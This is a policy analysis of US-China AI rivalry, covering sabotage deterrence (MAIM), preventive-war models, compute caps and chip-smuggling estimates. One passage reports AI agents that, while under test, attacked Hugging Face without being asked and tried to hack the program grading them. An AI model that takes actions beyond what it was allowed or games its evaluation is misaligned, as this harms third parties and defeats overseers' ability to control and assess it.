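
1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
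2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the model, its training data or the plants that make its chips.
3. Hackers openly attack power stations or cooling systems.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps of the escalation ladder to be enough. They cite the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 while the operators saw normal readings. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to tell each other what the steps are and to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

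Chip controls play a limited part in this plan because it relies on sabotage against China. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips much as they track uranium, with records of who owns each chip and more inspectors to catch smugglers. The main purpose of these controls is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, which the threat of sabotage might not deter.

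MAIM is therefore a reason to doubt that chip controls will give the United States a long and safe lead. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China will tolerate being behind only until the American lead begins to look decisive. Denying China chips would not remove its ability to respond, because sabotage doesn't require a large cluster.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes the MAIM paper's claim that MAIM describes the world as it is from its claim that governments should strengthen it. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. There is little evidence for the first so far. No government has admitted to sabotaging a rival's leading AI project, but this would be expected either if deterrence worked or if no government yet took superintelligence seriously enough to attempt sabotage.

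### Detection, red lines and escalation

Many of MAIM's critics work at RAND, an American research institute that helped develop nuclear strategy in the 1950s. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) find several weaknesses in the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence.

One difficulty is detection. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look from outside just like one that will produce a better chatbot. The decisive step might also be a new algorithm, which satellites can't see. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for detection, since a frontier project employs many people and is hard to keep secret. Spies might be able to get in, but they would have more trouble understanding what they found, because even developers don't know how capable a model will be until they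 have trained and tested it. Goldstein raises the same difficulty in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he argues that people and AI systems in conflict could easily misjudge each other's strength because AI capabilities are so hard to measure.

Even with good intelligence, each government would have to decide how much progress by its rival to tolerate. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear red line, since everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off. AI improves by degrees, so a government could always wait for one more model. Hendrycks and colleagues single out the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without people, which could make progress extremely fast. They call this an "intelligence recursion", and it is probably the best candidate for a red line. But companies can automate their research one task at a time, so a rival would struggle to tell when they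 had crossed it.

Escalation may be the most serious problem. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate if attacked, but under MAIM it has to strike first at a nuclear-armed country that has not attacked anyone. That country may retaliate, and it may not be able to tell sabotage of its AI project from the start of a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an attacker would begin with covert methods and would seldom need missiles.

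That answer holds only as long as covert sabotage works. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that MAIM, unlike a race, is meant to slow both sides down. But it warns of a "dangerously unstable situation" if developers protect their projects so well against hackers and insiders that only missiles can stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues think full protection is impractical, because burying a giant data centre would take years longer and cost far more, and hackers could still attack its power supply.

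On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started fires, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone that hit nearby. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The strikes show that cheap drones can disable such buildings. They are weak evidence about whether MAIM would stay limited, because Iran was already at war and was retaliating rather than trying to stop an AI project.

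MAIM may also involve more than two countries. IAPS points out that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. An agreement between the US and China about red lines would not bind Russia, and an American company hit by an anonymous cyberattack might not know whether to blame Russia or China.

### Why a declining country may attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave several explanations for why they sometimes don't, including the *commitment problem*, which Robert Powell later developed. A rising country may sincerely promise a declining one a fair share of future gains, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining country knows this, so it may prefer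 to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A small example shows how this works. Two countries dispute a prize that is worth 1 now and 9 later, or 10 in total. The later value is so much larger because, say, advanced AI will make control of the region far more valuable. The declining country would win a war today with probability 0.5, and the winner would keep the whole prize for good. War costs each side 1. Attacking now is therefore worth

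10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4

to the declining country.

If it keeps the peace, the most that it can get today is the whole of the current prize, which is worth 1. What it can get later depends on *q*, its chance of winning a war at that point. The rising country would win such a war with probability 1 − *q* and would also pay 1 to fight it, so it expects 9(1 − *q*) − 1 from fighting. It will refuse any settlement that leaves it with less. The most it will concede is the rest of the later prize:

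9 − [9(1 − *q*) − 1] = 9*q* + 1

The best peace on offer is worth 1 + 9*q* + 1 to the declining country. The final 1 is the rising country's own cost of war, which it would give up to avoid fighting. The declining country attacks if the total is less than 4.

| Later chance of winning (*q*) | Value of attacking now | Best value of peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1 + 1.8 + 1 = 3.8 | attack |
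| 0.3 | 4.0 | 1 + 2.7 + 1 = 4.7 | peace is possible |

The turning point is at *q* = 2/9, or about 0.22. Just below it, war is wasteful because each country can expect only 4 from fighting, whereas an equal split of the prize would give each 5. But at *q* = 0.2 the declining country needs 3 of the later 9, and the rising country would hand over at most 2.8 once it was strong. Peace at *q* = 0.3 isn't certain either, because the table is based on the declining country getting the best settlement available. If the rising country drove the hardest possible bargain later, the declining country would gain by attacking at any *q* below about 0.44.

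The losses from war matter as much as the shift in power. If the declining country would lose 3 by attacking instead of 1, because its enemy had nuclear weapons, the attack would be worth only 2, and the best peace would always be worth at least as much. If each side would lose only 0.2 and the chance of success were the same, the declining country would do better by attacking for any *q* below 0.4, even if it were offered the best settlement. This is awkward for MAIM, because smaller losses from sabotage make the threat more believable but also make a government more willing to carry it out.

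Chip controls could make China more or less likely to attack. If they cut its chance of winning a later war from 0.3 to 0.2, China attacks when peace would otherwise have been possible. But if they also weaken its forces enough to cut its chance of winning now from 0.5 to 0.45, the attack is worth only 3.5 and the best peace is again better for China. The risk of attack is greatest if controls reduce China's future strength more than its present strength. That seems likely for a war over Taiwan, which would depend mostly on ships and missiles China already has, while the chips it can't buy today would be used to train AI in later years.

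Dropping the controls wouldn't remove the risk of preventive attack. If China then seemed likely to overtake the United States, Washington would become the declining power and might consider attacking first.

### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash identify the variables that push leaders towards or away from preventive war and use them to assess how strong this motive would be in a race for AGI. They conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if leaders also expect the change to come fast and the first country's advantage to last.

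In the worked example, explosive growth makes the later prize large, and a fast and lasting advantage for the other side makes *q* small. If the later prize were worth 2 instead of 9, attacking now would be worth 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, while the best peace would be worth at least 2. So a leader who thinks AI will be about as important as the internet has little reason to start a war over it.

Leaders would also have to believe that an attack would work. Engineers would keep their knowledge after a data centre was destroyed, and copies of the model may exist elsewhere. If sabotage delays a rival by only a year, the attacker suffers all the consequences of a confrontation and soon faces the same decision again, against an angrier and better defended opponent.

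Chinese leaders have given few signs of holding all these beliefs, and their patience over the H200s in Hong Kong suggests that they don't. But beliefs can change quickly after a surprising model appears, so the risk is hard to estimate.

In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a dilemma in the study, which RAND also issued as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become would help them prepare, but it could also persuade them that they have to attack. Keeping them ignorant is also risky, because they would then form their views in a hurry during a crisis.

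A RAND exercise gives the worry some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes how participants recommended US government responses to the development of AGI in a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal decision process. Participants' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended partly on what they meant by AGI. People can be bolder in an exercise than in office, where their mistakes have consequences. Still, it is worrying that the participants most inclined to act forcefully also favoured bypassing procedures that might catch an error.

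### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would rush to build AGI, leaving out the possibility of war. Each country chooses either a cautious pace or a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either rushes, both countries' payoffs are reduced by *c* to account for a possible catastrophe.

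Rushing against a cautious rival pays if the expected gain is greater than that cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The expected gain from rushing is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The result depends on whether the shared cost is smaller or larger than that:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if *c* = 1 | Own payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | 6.0 | 6.0 |
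| rush | cautious | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| cautious | rush | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| rush | rush | 5.0 | 3.0 |

When *c* is 1, each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When *c* is 3, a country should be cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, but it should still rush if it expects its rival to rush, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and rushing gives it a better chance of winning. Agreeing that AGI is dangerous is therefore not enough to stop the race, because each government also needs some way to know what the other is doing.

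Chip controls could affect this calculation in two ways. A secure American lead might leave both countries with little to gain by rushing, since the United States would probably win at either pace. That would bring 0.5 − *x* closer to zero, which supports Amodei's view that a lead can make caution possible. But controls may also convince Beijing that an American winner would treat it badly, which would make losing worse and so increase *A* − *B*. Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical, so their analysis can't show which effect is larger. They suggest that future work could change such assumptions, for example by allowing unequal payoffs and different perceptions of the risks.

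The paper also models a race over many rounds, in which AGI arrives in any given round with a fixed probability. Until then, each country benefits from ordinary AI progress. With the numbers above, *c* at 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, two countries that each commit to one pace will stay cautious if caution yields only 0.07 more per round than rushing. At a 50 percent chance, it has to yield 0.6 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is when it would be most useful. Caution may not yield more at all, because faster developers usually have better products to sell.

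Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) includes the sabotage that Abraham and colleagues leave out. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in Root's basic game, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. He then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

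Root's result counts against MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will make sabotage itself unnecessary, but in Root's basic game both sides carry it out. Neither RAND model is evidence of what real governments will do, since the results follow from the payoffs the modellers chose. But both suggest that the two countries cooperate only if they fear a shared danger more than they fear each other.

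### Striking first or riding it out

American strategists have started to consider what Washington should do if China gets close to AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, drew headlines about military strikes on Chinese data centres. It recommends a "scenario exercise" on when American leaders might step in to keep China from building AGI and what means they might use, but none of its nine recommendations is to carry out such strikes. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

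Stokes discusses strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China has finished developing it. He treats them as one option to study alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons and consider the risk of a general war. At an event after the report came out, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over what they might do in the future "the height of recklessness".

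An exercise could usefully show officials how bad a preventive strike would be, but it could also make a strike seem like a normal option. Chinese planners will read about the exercise either way. Much of the report gives reasons not to strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at one moment that others can observe. If so, a president might have to decide whether to go to war without knowing whether China was close to AGI or already had it.

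In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead worry that the belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. In nuclear strategy, a country can "ride out" an attack if enough of its forces would survive to respond, so it doesn't have to rush to fire first. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to leave the country able to cope whoever gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

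In the worked example, Rideout raises *q*. A country that expects a decent chance later, even from behind, doesn't need to attack now. Rideout also makes an attack on the United States less rewarding. But the strategy may not be possible. If the first AGI could disarm every rival within weeks, resilient power grids and spare data centres wouldn't help much, and nobody will know in advance whether it can do this.

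Rideout also conflicts with MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on AI projects being easy to sabotage, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to be hard to sabotage. If only the United States protected its projects, China would lose the quieter ways to stop an American breakthrough and might consider missile strikes more seriously. Resilience is therefore safer if both countries have it and neither believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which is sensible but works only if each government has grounds to believe the other's assurances.

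Stokes's proposal and the Rideout strategy are more compatible than their reputations suggest. Stokes also wants talks with Beijing about AGI, and a government that followed the Rideout strategy could still run his exercise. But the two approaches would start to diverge well before a crisis. Spending on resilience is useful whether or not AGI arrives, while a plan for strikes is useful only if officials are confident they can recognise the right moment to strike.

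### Whether Taiwan's foundries would be a target

TSMC's plants are an obvious target for a Chinese government that wants to stop American AI. They make most of the processors American developers use, and Hendrycks and colleagues list chip plants among the things insiders could sabotage. Some Chinese planners might see an attack on the plants as less escalatory than one on American soil, such as on a data centre in Texas, because the United States has not promised to defend Taiwan and Beijing considers it Chinese territory.

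A Chinese missile strike on Taiwan's chip foundries would probably be a misjudgement. It would kill people there and could bring the United States and Japan into the conflict. Beijing would be starting the war over the island by attacking factories, and would lose the surprise it might want for an invasion.

Destroying the foundries would also do little to stop an imminent breakthrough, because an American developer a few months away from AGI could finish training on chips TSMC had already delivered. The damage would come over the following years, when developers couldn't get new chips to expand their clusters or replace broken ones. An attack on the foundries therefore makes more sense for a government that fears ten years of slow decline than for one that fears a breakthrough next month. But a government with ten years has other options, such as building up its own chip industry, which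 China is already doing.

Covert sabotage is more plausible. Contaminated chemicals or malicious code in a factory's machines could spoil wafers for weeks and look like an accident, so Beijing could deny responsibility. But production would recover, so China would have to repeat the sabotage without getting caught. A blockade could hold up chip exports for longer without damaging the plants, and Beijing could lift it in return for concessions. But a blockade would be an act of war, and each side's losses would depend on how much it relies on Taiwan's chips.

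## The case for governing compute jointly

A government that fears its rival's AI can threaten to sabotage it or agree with the rival on limits for both countries. Supporters of an agreement start from the dangers that the United States and China share. Either country could lose control of a powerful AI system, terrorists could misuse either country's models, and a faulty system could cause a serious accident. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances.

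Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but he fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet, which would hurt China as much as the United States.

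A country that slows down alone gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates about a year, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would have less to copy. A joint pause would last longer, but Scher and colleagues expect developers elsewhere to catch up within a couple of years unless the two countries also stop them.

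A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, models when two rivals would both hold back. In one outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while its rival sprints to overtake it. The rival stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe enough, but cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. If that's right, exchanging evidence about accidents could help make an agreement possible.

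An agreement also needs something both sides can count. The American-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers, which satellites could see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Inspectors could count chips much as satellites counted launchers, but finding out what the chips were computing would be harder.

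### From a hotline to monitored data centres

Proposals for joint governance range from an exchange of warnings to control over nearly every large group of AI chips.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and notification | nothing, but governments report incidents and large training runs | each government, using its own intelligence | a protest and less trust |
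| Common testing | the release of dangerous models | independent testers | the government blocks the release |
| Caps on training | the size of training runs, or the compute available for them | auditors inside the companies | penalties for the company; the other country may drop its own cap |
| Monitored sites | large training runs, chips outside the sites and some research | inspectors and intelligence agencies | sanctions, then possibly disruption of the project |

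A hotline is useful if an AI system causes damage that looks deliberate. If runaway American agents attacked Chinese banks, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. The White House took steps towards such a hotline with China in September 2026, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Notification would add routine reports on large training runs. Sastry and colleagues discuss having both developers and cloud providers report training compute, which would let officials compare the two accounts. They also discuss an international registry of AI chips. A government could still leave a secret project out of what it reports.

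Common tests would go further. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes rules mainly for the US federal government, but Beijing could adopt similar ones. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), outside testers would check any model above a compute threshold for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, a risk of losing control, and the ability to automate AI research. The threshold only determines which models need testing, so setting it badly does less harm than setting a cap badly. But tests before release can come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

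Caps would slow development itself. Governments could forbid training runs above a certain size, or they could limit the share of compute that a company uses to improve its models. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the work done with the safety share, so auditors wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, and a company that used this share to improve its models would also help its competitors.

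AI Futures Project designed these shares for American companies. It thinks an international version would need closer auditing, and that the US and China would struggle to agree on auditors. A long international slowdown would also leave both countries with many chips. If the deal collapsed, they could switch those chips back to training, and progress might then be extremely fast. The group's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

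Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the most demanding design. They would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips at monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the job. The United States and China would lead an executive council, but each would gather its own intelligence on the other. If sanctions and visa bans failed to stop a violator, members could disrupt its project by other means, with the same dangers as deterrence by sabotage.

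People could keep using today's AI models, and safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. But the ban on more powerful AI might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. MIRI accepts such a long ban because it expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would probably prefer testing or a looser cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

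### What a threshold allows, and for how long

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation (the share of peak speed that they reach in practice) and the running time. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × days × 86,400

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation for 29 days:

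1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 29 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁴

A training run of 10²⁴ operations would just reach the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban. The ban is stricter than President Biden's 2023 order, which only required developers to report runs a hundred times larger. It is also stricter than the American rule on rented chips, which lets a data centre rent about 760 H200s to Chinese companies, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days.

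MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips fits its thresholds fairly well. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, although they could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in 18 days. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so an agreement would have to state how to count operations at each precision.

Better algorithms could erode such a threshold within a few years. If Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual fall in the cost of a given capability is right, and better algorithms account for all of it, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would soon need far fewer:

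| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 390 |

The model falls below the ban's threshold after about three years and four months, or after twice as long if the improvement is only twofold a year.

Governments could keep lowering the ban's threshold. To keep up with a fourfold annual improvement, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ operations in four years, and 16 H100s can perform that many in a week. Inspectors would then have to watch university laboratories and small companies as well as large data centres.

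MIRI's alternative is to restrict research on better algorithms. Its agreement would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But policing researchers is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it gives up much of what makes compute attractive to govern. A compute cap without research limits is therefore better suited to gaining a few years than to a lasting ban.

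### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, as quoted by AI Futures Project, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, which a government could support without yet agreeing to a slowdown.

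Anthropic's recommendations on China that May did not include slowing down, but in September Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly controlled agents might do. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available. He argues that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

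Amodei asks governments to require all frontier developers to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's. He also asks them to help companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, which according to The New Indian Express would require an exemption from competition law, and to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The newspaper describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT. The newspaper's columnist Aditya Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast AI is improving itself.

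In November Amodei proposed principles for an American law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Swedish statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

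A waiting period doesn't depend on counting operations, so better algorithms don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. But evaluators need access to a company's internal work to check that it is waiting. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. He is right to ask, because the danger of falling behind China is not a reason to reject a pause that China joins and keeps.

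The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged Washington and Beijing to use their September talks to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Sovereignty, third countries and concentrated power

China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from AI governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge is partly fair, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. It applies less to MIRI's agreement, under which export controls would mainly apply to countries that hadn't joined. An equal cap on training would also require a bigger sacrifice from the United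 States than from China, since American companies have far more chips and would have to give up their lead.

Governing compute jointly would require both countries to let inspectors see buildings that hold military and commercial secrets. Supporters usually reply that each would get the same access in return, as Washington and Moscow did when they inspected each other's missile bases. This would persuade a government only if it feared its rival's AI more than the inspections.

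Other countries would also have to live with limits that Washington and Beijing negotiated. Sinha points out that Amodei's measures for slowing China would slow India too. Under MIRI's draft, countries that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the executive council could admit more members. Third countries would also benefit from preventing a disaster they did nothing to cause. But they wouldn't get a vote just because they benefit, so countries such as India might reasonably demand seats on the council before accepting its inspectors.

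A body that can decide who trains powerful AI might abuse that power, and companies might use the rules to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to giving him so much influence over the remedy when Anthropic is winning the race. Sastry and colleagues suggest safeguards against misuse of compute governance, including exemptions for small-scale computing, privacy protections, procedural checks and periodic review of which technologies need controls.

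Simple numerical limits are cruder than risk ratings, but they also leave officials less discretion to abuse. AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally, whereas a government could punish a company it disliked by rating its models as too risky.

Concentrated power is also a danger without an agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an international halt with an American government project to dominate AI. They rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, as medium under a halt and high under the American project. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under the American project. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, but even they think a halt could be abused.

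## How far the controls have held back Chinese AI

The value of the American chip controls and how much each country would give up under a joint limit on compute both depend on how far behind China is in AI. People who argue about whether the controls work often mean different things by "work". The controls could reduce the number of chips China has, delay its best models, or change how fast its chip industry grows. China could be short of chips and still train good models. The controls could also make its chip industry grow faster, but it might still make far fewer chips than Nvidia would have sold there.

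### China's stock of chips

The United States has about 74 percent of the world's advanced AI compute and China has 14 or 15 percent, according to a widely repeated estimate. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 for its version. The figures probably come from a dataset of GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. For May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share of the clusters' performance at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. In a 2026 note, the Federal Reserve warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

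Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has newer figures, which come from customs records and cover chips rather than known clusters. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, breaks the same data down by year. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, more than its share of compute, so its average chip is much weaker.

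Counting by owner gives China even less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100:

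| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. This percentage matches the old cluster figure only by coincidence, since more than a third of that total is in other countries.

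A companion article by ChinaTalk also arrives at 2.8 million, based on what Chinese AI services need. The agreement offers limited support for that figure because the article's result depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It estimates that China's training and inference require at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment. At 10 percent the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. A ChinaTalk reader offered a better check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for chips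 inside the country.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on cases of diverted chips, allowing for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and the other based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells.

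The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them account for almost 90 percent of that total: the alleged $2.5 billion diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the unproven suspicion against Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 of them. The share of smuggling that comes to light is even more uncertain. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

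Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. But ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from its method, so the three estimates could share the same errors. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

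Rented chips are even harder to count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026, which would add a third to what China has at home. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60 percent to China's own compute, and ChinaTalk's medians imply 56 percent. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may now reduce all these figures.

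China still has only a small fraction as much compute as the United States, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every top-scoring model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This second figure compares types of release rather than countries, but writers often treat it as China's lag because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters.

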